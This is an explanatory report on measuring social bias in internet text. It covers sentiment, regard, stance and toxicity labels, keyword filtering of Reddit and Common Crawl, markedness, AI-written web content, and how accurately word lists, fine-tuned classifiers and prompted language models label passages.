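# Measuring social bias in internet text with language-model sentiment analysis

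## The basic ideas of measuring bias in web text

Social bias here means a systematic difference in how people describe or treat groups, to the disadvantage of some. To measure it in internet text, researchers collect passages that mention a group, such as women, Muslims or disabled people, label each passage by how favourable it is, and compare the label counts across groups. A language model (the labelling model) assigns the labels, since millions of passages are too many for people to read.

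The passages come from a web corpus, a large collection of text gathered from the internet. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the corpus developers use most to train large language models. Other corpora cover a single site. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 related to race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight or skin tone.

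*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a sentence from Common Crawl, which reports that three white men assaulted another man while making racist remarks. A keyword search finds the word "white", and a small model checks that the word refers to people rather than, for example, paint. A second model labels how the sentence portrays those people. The label here is negative because the three men commit a crime. The labels are then counted for each group, and the groups are compared. In the team's sample, over 20% of the sentences about white people had a negative label, a higher share than for any other racial or ethnic group in the study (African, Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and Latino people).

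A likely reason for this odd result is that writers in English seldom mention that someone is white unless race is already the subject, a habit linguists call markedness. When race is the subject, the news is often bad. The count may therefore be accurate without showing which groups people online despise most.

### What the counts are for

Some researchers measure bias in web text to study public attitudes. As Hemmatian and colleagues point out, surveys and laboratory experiments observe attitudes under conditions that a researcher has set up, whereas Reddit users write unprompted. But a post is not itself an attitude, and the team's labels describe features of the language. The team leaves it to others to establish the link between text and belief. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure.

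Others want to audit the text used to train AI models. Udagawa and colleagues, for example, worry that a model will learn lopsided descriptions and repeat them. They propose removing negative sentences until they make up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. In their sample, this cut the chance that a sentence about white people contained "supremacist" to 19% of its former value. They did not train a model on the filtered text because it would have cost too much, so the benefit to the model remains a conjecture.

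The same passage can matter a great deal for auditing training text and hardly at all for studying attitudes. The crime report reveals almost nothing about what its writer thinks of white people, but it matters to an auditor because a model trains on its words regardless of the writer's opinion. Similarly, a researcher studying attitudes will want to exclude posts by bots, but an auditor has to count them if the training text includes them.

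### Sentiment, regard, stance and toxicity

Suppose a local paper prints this sentence: "The town is in mourning after a gunman opened fire on Muslims leaving Friday prayers at the mosque." Whether it is negative depends on which label one means.

Sentiment is the positive, neutral or negative tone of a whole passage. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) asked people to label tweets by the kind of language the speaker was using, and counted sadness and anger as negative along with criticism. By that standard, the mosque report is clearly negative.

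Regard is the positive, neutral or negative light in which a passage puts one particular group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced the term because sentiment tools overlooked bias that any reader could see. Two popular tools rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" neutral. The team told its annotators that regard changes only with new information about a person's characteristics. Being fired therefore tends to lower it and being laid off does not, and a murder leaves regard for the victim where it was. So the mosque report is neutral in its regard for Muslims. (The gunman comes off badly, but nobody is measuring regard for gunmen.)

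Sheng and colleagues compared human labels for sentiment and regard in 302 sentences written by two language models. The rank correlation between the two labels was 0.95 for sentences describing how people thought of someone, and 0.70 for sentences describing a job. Praise and insults contain adjectives that set the tone, while a sentence can give someone a low-status job in neutral language. All the sentences continued openings such as "The woman worked as", so these figures are a poor guide to news reports, where victims are common and sentiment and regard may differ more.

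Stance is a writer's position for or against a target, which the passage need not mention. From a tweet calling Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", Mohammad and colleagues infer that the writer is probably against Donald Trump. A passage can also express positive sentiment while opposing its target. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", which is positive in sentiment but against Trump. Among the Mohammad team's 2016 training tweets about atheism, 60% used positive language and 59% opposed atheism, presumably because many of them praised God. To test how well sentiment alone could predict stance, the team converted human sentiment labels into "for" and "against", using whichever conversion worked best for each topic. The predictions averaged 53 out of 100 on a score that accounts for both missed cases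 and false alarms. The mosque report's writer opposes the attack, and no reader would infer a stance against Muslims.

Toxicity is offensive language that attacks or threatens a group or incites hatred or violence against it. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, give the example "I hate Latinos". The mosque report contains no toxic language. A developer can remove toxicity one sentence at a time, which isn't true of the problem Udagawa and colleagues study. They cite a news sentence about people protesting against racist white police officers. The sentence is legitimate news and harmless alone, but it could reinforce a stereotype if a corpus held far too many like it.

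The choice of label can therefore determine the finding. A corpus full of sympathetic reports about attacks on Muslims would score as strongly negative on sentiment, and a careless analyst would conclude that its authors disliked Muslims. Measuring regard avoids that mistake, but it can miss an association between Muslims and violence. A reader who encounters Muslims only in stories about gunfire may come to connect the two, regardless of who did the shooting.

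A difference in any of these labels is also not enough to show social bias. Gallegos and colleagues reserve that term for unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries", so the high negative share for white people would not count without further argument. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) looks instead for words or constructions that imply prejudice against a group, and the report of the 3:25 a.m. assault contains none. Counting can show that a corpus describes two groups differently, but deciding whether the difference puts anyone at a disadvantage requires a separate judgement.

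### From word lists to language models

The oldest automatic method is the word list. A researcher sorts or scores words in advance, and a program tallies them in each text. The General Inquirer worked this way in the 1960s, and VADER, a 2014 tool for social media, adds rules to a scored list. Word lists let researchers compare the tone of far more text than they could read. But a tally cannot show whom the tone concerns, and it misses sentiment that no scored word expresses, which is probably why the pimp example was scored as neutral.

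Word embeddings made it possible to detect associations that nobody states outright. An embedding gives each word a position in a space of, typically, 300 dimensions, and training moves words that occur in similar contexts close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a test of bias. Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair, for example, names with pleasant or unpleasant words. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity of two word vectors, a measure of how nearly they point the same way. For each name one takes the average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracts the average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones:

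association(name) = mean cos(name, pleasant) − mean cos(name, unpleasant)

One then compares the averages for two sets of names. In an embedding trained on web text, European-American names were closer to the pleasant words than African-American names, and male names were closer to career words while female names were closer to family words.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) combined the two methods by running the test with larger vocabularies from LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology. It found the ethnic gap again, but no clear difference in positive and negative emotion between male and female names. A corpus can therefore associate women with family and men with careers without showing a gap in sentiment between them.

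Bias has a broad meaning in such a test. Narayanan explained in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft paper, that the team used the word in a morally neutral sense. It covered racial prejudice, but also the preference for flowers over insects and the real share of women in 50 occupations, which the embedding predicted well. A commenter, Harald Korneliussen, pointed out that a text ranting against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association.

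Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared embeddings from each decade of the twentieth century to track stereotypes over time, even in years without surveys on them. The adjectives most tied to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" around 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" by 1990. In the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were closer to terms such as "terror" and "bomb" than words for Christianity were, and the association grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The team warned that text printed in 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time.

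An embedding of this type has one vector per word for the whole corpus, so it cannot show how many passages produced an association, or which ones. It also cannot distinguish a bombing by Muslims from an attack on them, because both put "mosque" near words for violence. The method also requires words that are specific to each group. Garg and colleagues identified ethnic groups by surname and had to leave out Black Americans, because the surname list for Black Americans was almost identical to the one for White Americans.

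Trained classifiers again scored single passages, but now took the group being discussed into account. Sheng and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model that reads each word in its context, on 212 sentences that people had labeled for regard. The resulting classifier beat every alternative they tried, including off-the-shelf sentiment tools, by more than 20 percentage points, although the test set had only 30 sentences. Its training sentences all followed a few templates, which made it hard to use on the varied syntax of real web pages.

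Prompted language models removed much of that obstacle. Udagawa and colleagues defined regard in ordinary English, had a large model called Mixtral apply the definition to real web sentences, and trained a smaller, faster model on the resulting labels, a procedure called distillation. Researchers can now search millions of passages for a property they can define in a paragraph. In their results, the words that occur unusually often with "Arab" are mostly predictable names, such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". When the score also includes regard, "terrorist" and "bomb" rise to the top on the negative side, and "generosity" and "hospitality" appear on the positive side. Adding regard also nearly doubled the share of stereotypes from a published list about nationalities that appeared among the 100 highest-scoring words.

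### Two things called bias

When a language model labels the text, "bias" can refer to two things. The text may describe groups unequally, which is what the researcher hopes to measure, or the model may make more mistakes about one group than about another. Gallegos and colleagues list this unequal performance as a social bias in its own right, citing toxicity detectors that wrongly label tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English.

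A raw sentiment score combines bias in the text with the model's errors. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 passages about each of two groups, A and B, and 200 in each set are negative. The model labels all of these correctly, but it also wrongly labels as negative 5% of the other 800 passages about A (40) and 15% of the other 800 about B (120). It therefore scores 24% of the passages about A and 32% of those about B as negative, an eight-point gap in a corpus that treats the groups alike. The same error can hide a real difference. If 280 of the passages about A were negative, the scores would be 31.6% and 32%, nearly equal even though the corpus treats A worse.

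Labelling models differ enough for this to matter in practice. Hemmatian and colleagues ran three established sentiment tools over the same sample of about 60,000 Reddit posts, and the tools labelled 64%, 35% and 20% of them negative. A tool whose error rates are the same for every group still preserves the order of the groups, provided it does better than chance. Error rates that differ between groups can distort the comparison, and there is a reason to expect such differences. As the same team notes, a model trained on text that ties a group to hostile language can carry that association into its labels, and the error then adds to the difference under study.

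Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's labels may be biased, and therefore so may those of the small model trained on them. They suggest collecting labels from a varied group of people or other language models. Using people may well help, but other language models are a weaker safeguard because many were also trained on Common Crawl and may have the same biases.

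## Finding the passages that mention a group

Errors can enter the comparison before the labelling model processes any passages, because a researcher first has to find the passages about each group. The obvious way is to search for group terms, which are words that may name a social group, such as "Asian", "blind" or "gay". This search also finds passages that use the words in other ways, as in "blind date", "Asian cuisine" and the name of Walter White, the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. Udagawa and colleagues give further examples from Common Crawl, including a film with "poor" reviews, a photographer whose first name is Christian, and a sentence about female fireflies.

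Hemmatian and colleagues describe such false matches as statistical noise. They can do more harm than that, because they have a tone of their own and some group terms attract far more of them than others. If f is the share of false matches among the passages a search returns, then

measured negative share = (1 − f) × negative share of relevant passages + f × negative share of false matches

Searching for a group's name can distort its sentiment score by matching passages that aren't about the group. If 20% of the passages about Black people and 20% of those about Hispanic people are negative, the two groups should get the same score. But half the passages containing "black" might be about dresses, coffee and chess pieces, with only 4% of those negative. The score for Black people would then be 12%, while the score for Hispanic people would stay close to 20%, because nearly all passages containing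 "Hispanic" are about them. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the text is less negative about Black people. Searching for "poor" would make the score for poor people too negative, because passages about poor reviews and poor workmanship are nearly always negative. Collecting more text would not help, because the number of false matches would grow with it.

### Filtering Reddit posts

Hemmatian and colleagues built their Reddit corpus, ISAAC, around six distinctions: straight and gay, White and Black, young and old, abled and disabled, thin and fat, and light-skinned and dark-skinned. They filtered the posts in four steps.

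1. A program searched an archive of Reddit for keywords naming either side of each distinction. The team compiled the lists from thesauri and added slurs and slang from Wikipedia. It searched the whole site, so a remark about a gay character in a film forum counts as much as one in a forum for gay users.
2. A language-identification program, fastText, removed posts that were not in English. "Gay", for instance, is also a word in Filipino, Spanish and French.
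3. A relevance classifier for each distinction removed posts that used the keywords in another sense. The team made these classifiers by further training RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on about 1,500 posts per distinction that two trained annotators had judged.
4. Pattern rules removed phrases that the classifiers kept getting wrong, such as "Walter White" and "black-and-white".

Under the annotators' instructions, a post was relevant if it referred to a person or group as, say, gay or straight, "even in passing". A long complaint about a landlord could therefore enter the corpus because it mentions once that he is gay, and a sentiment tool would score the whole complaint.

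After each stage, annotators read a random sample of the remaining posts and counted the irrelevant ones. The last column below shows the results of the final audit, in which two people read each comment. In the lower figure, a comment counts as irrelevant only if both raters rejected it. In the higher figure, it counts as irrelevant if at least one rater did not accept it.

| Distinction | Irrelevant after the classifier | After the first pattern rules | Final audit |
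|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 20.5% | 7.0% | 3.0–6.0% |
| Age | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.0–2.0% |
| Body weight | 16.5% | 3.0% | 3.0–4.0% |
| Race | 51.0% | 31.0% | 5.3–8.0% |
| Sexuality | 14.5% | 3.0% | 2.0–5.0% |
| Skin tone | 44.0% | 34.0% | 4.7–9.3% |
| All six | – | – | 3.3–6.1% |

Relevant posts were hardest to identify for race and skin tone. On test posts set aside from its training sample, 81% of the posts that the race classifier accepted were relevant, but when annotators read 200 posts from its actual output, about half were irrelevant. A second set of pattern rules did not solve the problem, so the team retrained both classifiers with an extra penalty for accepting an irrelevant post, and kept only posts that the classifiers rated more than 60% likely to be relevant. This reduced the share of irrelevant posts for race to 6.7%.

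The remaining false matches can distort a score only modestly. With 8% false matches instead of 50%, the score for Black people in the example above would be 18.7%, close to the true 20%. But the team reports only one rate for each distinction, so the audit doesn't show whether "black" produces more false matches than "white", which would distort a comparison between the two.

Stricter filtering also loses relevant posts. On the original test of 150 posts, the retrained race classifier found 76% of the relevant ones, down from 81%. The final audit cannot detect this loss because the raters saw only posts that had passed the filter. The 76% figure also doesn't account for relevant posts that contained no keyword, such as one sneering at "those people" from the other side of town. The team tuned the classifier to drop borderline cases, and veiled hostility is probably common among them. If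 so, the corpus understates hostility towards some groups by an unknown amount.

### Filtering sentences from Common Crawl

Udagawa and colleagues work with single sentences and use a language model for most of the annotation. They chose 97 keywords in ten classes, including religion, nationality and dietary habits, and wrote a short definition for each, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity" for "Asian". For every keyword, they drew 1,000 sentences from Common Crawl and asked Mixtral whether the word referred to a person who fit the definition. They had Mixtral explain how the sentence used the word before answering yes, no or unsure, which improved its answers. They counted "unsure" as no.

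They then trained a small RoBERTa model on these answers. It takes a sentence, a keyword and the gloss, and predicts whether the keyword has that meaning in the sentence. For example, it accepts "a group of Asian visitors" and "rural children" but rejects "more traditional Asian cuisine" and "rural areas". Since the gloss is part of the input, one model can handle all 97 keywords, whereas ISAAC needed a separate classifier and a new set of human judgements for each distinction.

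To check the small model, the team compared its answers with Mixtral's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two models' average kappa across keywords was about 0.59, which would mean they agreed on roughly 80% of sentences if each accepted half. People also labelled sentences for a few keywords, and the kappas between people, and between people and the models, ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The team concludes that its models come close to human performance. That seems fair, but the models come close partly because people often disagree about whether a word refers to a person. The team also does not report what share of the accepted sentences were irrelevant, which one would need to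 know to estimate the effect on a group's score.

The two projects also search for different words. Udagawa and colleagues' list for race and ethnicity has seven ordinary words and no slurs. People who despise a group often call it by a slur, so this search will miss some of the most hostile sentences, while ISAAC's will find many of them. Either choice is defensible, but the difference makes negative shares from the two corpora hard to compare. Working with single sentences also misses relevant text. A reporter may identify a man as Arab once and then call him "he" for ten paragraphs, and only the sentence that identifies him would count.

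### Markedness

One of Udagawa and colleagues' examples is a sentence about "the youngest certified female yoga instructor in the United States". If the instructor had been a man, the writer might well have left out "male", and a search for group terms would have missed the sentence. A relevance filter can't correct this, because it only removes passages that the search has already found.

The cause is again markedness, which affects any group that writers treat as the default. Linguists first used the idea for grammar, where the English plural is marked with an "-s" and the singular has no ending. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, recounts how scholars later extended it to social categories. Masculinity tends to be the default for gender, as whiteness is for race in texts from the United States.

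Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for the male default in web text. They used word embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words from the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, and compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "somebody", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The general words appeared in contexts more like those of the words for men than those of the words for women. The difference was just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.465), conventionally a medium effect. They found smaller differences in the same direction for 538 adjectives that describe people (d = 0.286) and 252 verbs that describe what people do (d = 0.264).

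Words for women were also closer to traits stereotyped as feminine, such as "gentle", than to traits stereotyped as masculine, while words for men were about equally close to both. This result is harder to explain by the choice of words. One would expect it if writers treat men as people in general and women as a special kind of person. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possibly related pattern, in which words with more masculine associations tend to be slightly more abstract, even after controls for word frequency, length and emotional tone.

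This evidence for the gap in the sample is indirect, because embeddings measure the contexts of words, not how often writers leave out a person's gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) provides similarly indirect evidence about race. It tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces in three datasets, "a photo of a person" scored higher than "a photo of a white person". In two of the datasets, the neutral caption scored higher significantly less often for the other groups. This is probably because the captions CLIP was trained on seldom mention that someone is white.

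Passages that contain "white" are therefore an unusual sample of the passages about white people. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences about white people, of which 5,000 are negative. Only 1,000 of the sentences mention race, and because most of those are about racism or a police description of a suspect, 200 are negative. A keyword search would give a negative share of 20%, when the true share is 5%.

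ISAAC has the same problem with every distinction in which one group usually goes unnamed. Hardly anyone calls a person able-bodied or straight unless disability or sexuality is already the subject. Its posts about abled people therefore come mostly from discussions of disability, while its posts about disabled people can be about anything from work to a holiday. When Hemmatian and colleagues compare the two groups, they leave out posts that match keywords for both. This removes some of those discussions, but posts about abled people that never mention ability are still missing.

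Other clues could recover part of the missing text. Pronouns and first names often reveal gender, although Garg and colleagues found that surnames do little to distinguish Black from white Americans. Comparisons between two groups that writers usually name, such as Asian and Hispanic people in American text, should be less affected by missing text. Even there, people tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary, which is called reporting bias. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) notes that reporting bias overlaps with markedness. It also cites evidence that language models absorb markedness in training, so the labelling model itself may treat the phrase "white man" as unusual.

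### Who and what a web corpus leaves out

Even a search that found every mention of a group would show only how the people in the corpus write. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, as Hemmatian and colleagues point out, and ISAAC keeps only their English posts. The corpus has about 30 million authors, but each post counts equally, so someone who posts a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of someone who posts once. The number of posts also grew every year, so an average over the whole period from 2007 to 2023 mostly describes the later years. Moderation rules and the algorithms that decide which posts people see changed over the same period, and either change could alter what users write without changing what they believe.

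The team did not remove bots or set a minimum post length, preferring to leave those choices to later users. Anyone using the corpus to study attitudes therefore has to remove the bots first.

Common Crawl covers far more sites but has different gaps. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it contains only pages a crawler can reach. This excludes content in apps or behind logins and sites that block crawlers, including many of the major social media platforms. Pages behind paywalls are probably underrepresented too, according to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Much of the casual talk and professional journalism about social groups is therefore missing.

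The remaining pages are more commercial and local than the phrase "the internet" suggests. Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains by how well other sites link to them. In August 2026, the least connected 99% of domains held about 70% of the pages with a substantial amount of text. These domains include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Businesses mostly use such sites to attract customers, so the text is likely to be polite about almost everyone. A low share of negative passages in Common Crawl may therefore reflect the amount of advertising as much as goodwill.

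Language limits the sample further. About 36% of those pages were in English only, 25% combined English with another language, and 37% contained no English. An English-only study therefore leaves out more than a third of the crawl and cannot show, for example, how Arabic pages describe Arabs.

The gaps in Common Crawl matter less to someone auditing training text, since a model cannot learn from pages that its developers never collected. But developers filter the crawl before training on it. Udagawa and colleagues analysed sentences from a sample of about three million English documents, and a developer's filters may remove many of those sentences. An audit of the raw crawl is therefore only a rough guide to the text a particular model is trained on.

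### AI-written text

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of Common Crawl's pages with at least 500 characters of text contained writing that AI had produced or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has risen by about eight percentage points a year. The estimate is higher for pages only in English (33%) than for pages without English (17%), and higher for .com addresses (about 30%) than for .gov and .edu (6%).

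In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages from July 2026, a much lower share than Visokay and colleagues estimated. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, an open model from the company Pangram. The Pew team counted the pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the AI pages it missed and the human pages it flagged by mistake. In their tests on fully AI-written English text, the detector caught about 73%, and correcting for that would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the teams' different detector thresholds. On English pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a mistake, the detector flagged about 1% in the Pew study and 4.5% in the Visokay study, which suggests that Pew's stricter threshold also missed more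 AI text.

AI-generated text is more common on newer pages. The Pew team found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure for websites newly published by mid-2025, using samples from the Internet Archive.

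Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text is changing the web. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* (2026), they found support for only two, that the range of meanings is narrowing and that the tone is becoming more positive. Much else changed during the 33 months the study covers, so AI may not account for the whole shift in tone. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier comparisons of AI and human writing, found that AI text regularly has a more neutral sentiment, but that studies disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. In one study, AI-generated news contained less fear and anger than human news, and in another, AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

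These findings concern the tone of AI text in general, not how it describes particular groups, but they still complicate comparisons over time. If AI text is seldom negative, the share of negative passages about every group will fall as more of it reaches the web, even if human writers' views have not changed. Comparisons between groups can also mislead when AI writes more of the text about one of them. For example, a group that appears mainly on commercial pages would seem to gain favour relative to one that appears mainly on government sites.

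Researchers cannot easily remove the AI text. Pangram's open detector needs at least 50 words, which rules out most single sentences and many Reddit comments. It also makes more mistakes on some kinds of page than on others. It flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, so filtering with it could remove a lot of human writing by bilingual communities. Researchers studying public attitudes can avoid most of these problems by using only text from before ChatGPT, which covers all but the last 13 months of ISAAC. Auditors have to include the newer pages if developers train on them, and some of the bias in those pages may have come from earlier language models.

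## Labelling each passage with a language model

Once the irrelevant passages are gone, the rest need labels. Researchers choose among four kinds of labeller.

| Kind | What the researcher supplies | How it labels a passage | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored word list | The passage | Looks up the words and combines their scores | A score, usually from −1 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The passage, after training on examples that people labelled | Applies patterns learned from the examples | A probability for each label in a fixed set |
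| Prompted language model | The passage and written instructions, sometimes with a few examples | Generates an answer to the instructions | Text that contains the label |
| Distilled model | The passage, after training on examples that a large model labelled | Applies patterns learned from the examples | A probability for each label in a fixed set |

A post might read, "A deaf lawyer at my firm tore that awful contract apart." The writer dislikes the contract and admires the lawyer, so the sentiment is arguably negative while the regard for the lawyer is positive. Some labellers cannot separate the sentiment of a passage like this from the regard it shows for the person mentioned.

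### Word lists and fine-tuned classifiers

VADER looks up each word in its list, adjusts the scores for features such as negation, and adds them up. It then squeezes the total, x, into a range from −1 to 1:

compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

If "awful" scores −2 and the list contains no other word in the post, the result is −2/√19, or −0.46. By convention, any score of −0.05 or lower counts as negative. TextBlob, another popular tool, averages word scores from a dictionary that its makers developed on film reviews, and also rates how subjective the text is. Both tools would probably label the post negative because of a word about the contract. But they need very little computing power, they give the same answer every time, and anyone can check which words produced a score.

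A fine-tuned classifier learns from passages that people have labelled. Training usually starts with a model such as RoBERTa, which has already learned much about English from unlabelled text. The researcher adds an output for each label, runs the passages through the model, and adjusts its weights to make the human labels more probable. Hemmatian and colleagues used this method to detect posts that frame their subject in moral terms. Their classifier correctly labelled 75.5% of 2,682 Reddit comments held back from training, about half of which moralised.

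Such a classifier takes the whole sentence into account, so it could learn that tearing apart a bad contract is good lawyering. But it can predict only the kind of label it was trained on. If it was trained on tweets labelled for overall sentiment, it will return the overall sentiment of a post, and it can't be instructed to rate the post's regard for the lawyer instead.

### Three sentiment tools on the same posts

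Hemmatian and colleagues compared three sentiment tools on a sample of 60,551 posts. Stanza labelled 64.0% of the posts negative, VADER 35.1% and TextBlob 20.3%. Stanza therefore gave a negative label to at least 43.7% of the posts, more than 26,000, that TextBlob labelled neutral or positive. None of the three tools is a large language model. Stanza's sentiment tool is a neural network that labels single sentences.

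The tools disagree about which posts are more negative, as well as about where to set the cutoffs. The team adjusted for each tool's baseline, which should have removed most of the disagreement if Stanza were merely stricter, but agreement improved only slightly. VADER and TextBlob agreed with each other more than either did with Stanza, as one would expect, since both use word lists.

Averaging the three scores helps. The average had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .63, which the team calls moderate reliability. Roughly,

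ICC of the average = variance between posts / (variance between posts + variance from disagreement / 3)

The figure of .63 implies that a single tool would have a reliability of only about .36. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a typical agreement of about .6 even among trained human annotators of social media sentiment, though on a different scale that also has a maximum of 1.

Tools that share an error will agree on it, though, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. With a majority vote, one of the options the team offers corpus users, the two word lists would override Stanza whenever they made the same mistake. Keeping only the posts on which all three tools agree would discard the hard cases, such as sarcasm.

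Nobody knows which of the three negative shares is closest to the truth, because the ISAAC team measured how well the tools agreed but relied on outside benchmarks for their accuracy. In those benchmarks, VADER's scores correlated at .88 with human ratings of 4,000 tweets, TextBlob was right about 75% of the time on film reviews, and Stanza was right 70% of the time on a three-way test also built from film reviews. Reddit posts about race or disability are a different kind of text, so the tools may be less accurate on them.

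Newer classifiers have the same problem. The team also ran three emotion classifiers built on pre-trained language models. One labelled 83% of posts neutral, which the team attributes to the many neutral comments in that classifier's training data. Pairs of classifiers agreed poorly on a post's main emotion, with kappas between .01 and .33.

### Prompted models and neutral text

A large language model can label passages without training examples. The researcher writes a prompt that defines regard, lists the permitted answers and includes the post. The model generates a reply, and a program extracts the label. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the prompt includes some worked examples. Because the prompt is in ordinary English, the researcher can ask about the lawyer and not the contract.

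*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) compared prompts on two social science tasks and found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model. It recommends a separate validation test for each use.

Language models have been particularly weak at recognising neutral text. Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, gave five language models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that people had labelled neutral. The models mislabelled 62.5% to 90.2% of the tweets and 71.6% to 91.3% of the comments as positive or negative. Classifiers fine-tuned on the same two datasets made this mistake on 27% of the tweets and 21% of the comments. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

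The team blames mislabelled passages on the associations of particular words. A model labelled a post expressing surprise that tomorrow was Monday as negative, and the explanation it generated was that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. It labelled a headline about "courageous Americans" as positive on the grounds that being courageous is a good thing.

To see how general the pattern was, the team counted words from categories such as work, leisure and family in each neutral text, grouped texts with similar counts, and calculated each group's error rate. Groups with a higher share of work words had more texts wrongly labelled negative by a DeepSeek model (r = .77), and groups with a higher share of leisure words had more texts wrongly labelled positive by a Gemma model (r = .74). These correlations use each group's average error rate, which usually makes them higher than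 correlations across single texts. They also don't prove that the words caused the errors. Changing "Monday" to "Thursday" in a text and having the model label it again would test this more directly.

Some of the errors are also debatable, since many readers would call the headline about courageous Americans positive. The fine-tuned classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on labels from the same dataset, which reflected where its annotators drew the line around neutral. When the team applied the classifier trained on tweets to the Reddit comments, its error rate rose from 27% to 57%. That is still lower than the error rate of any of the five language models, but much of the classifier's lead had come from training on the same dataset it was tested on.

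Some of these words may appear more often in text about one group than another, which could bias comparisons between groups. GPT-4 and a Llama model both wrongly labelled passages as positive more often when the passages contained more family words. Caliskan and colleagues found that web text associates women with family more than it does men, so neutral passages about women could receive more undeserved positive labels. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle neutral text better.

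### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on a task close to this report's subject. They combined 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets, including stereotypes, hateful posts and sentences linking gender to occupations. The task was to identify whether each text was biased and, if so, which of nine demographic axes it targeted: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status, or physical appearance. They used about half the texts for training and the rest for testing.

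The main score is F1, which combines sensitivity (the share of biased texts that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "biased" labels that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The table shows results for deciding whether a text is biased at all. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that the model labels as biased. The fine-tuned models in the table were trained with extra weight on the less common kinds of examples.

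| Model | Method | F1 | False positive rate | Biased texts missed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompt with ten examples | 0.75 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 ms |
| GLM-4 (9B) | Prompt with ten examples | 0.87 | 77.5% | 2.3% | 385 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Prompt without examples | 0.83 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 545 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Prompt with ten examples | 0.89 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 ms |
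| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuning | 0.92 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuning | 0.94 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 ms |

RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, beat a model with hundreds of times as many parameters and ran about 45 times as fast. But the F1 scores make all the models look better than they are, because about 70% of the texts are biased. A program that labelled every text biased would score about 0.82, almost the same as Llama 3.1 without examples. The false positive rates are more informative. Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged more than half of the unbiased texts, and most web passages are unbiased, so in an audit its false positives would far outnumber the real cases.

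Examples made little difference unless they resembled the passage being labelled. Ten similar examples raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.83 to 0.89, while ten random ones raised it only to 0.84. Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen conversations with AI systems, did well on hateful posts but missed most stereotypes, so developers can't simply reuse a safety filter to audit training text.

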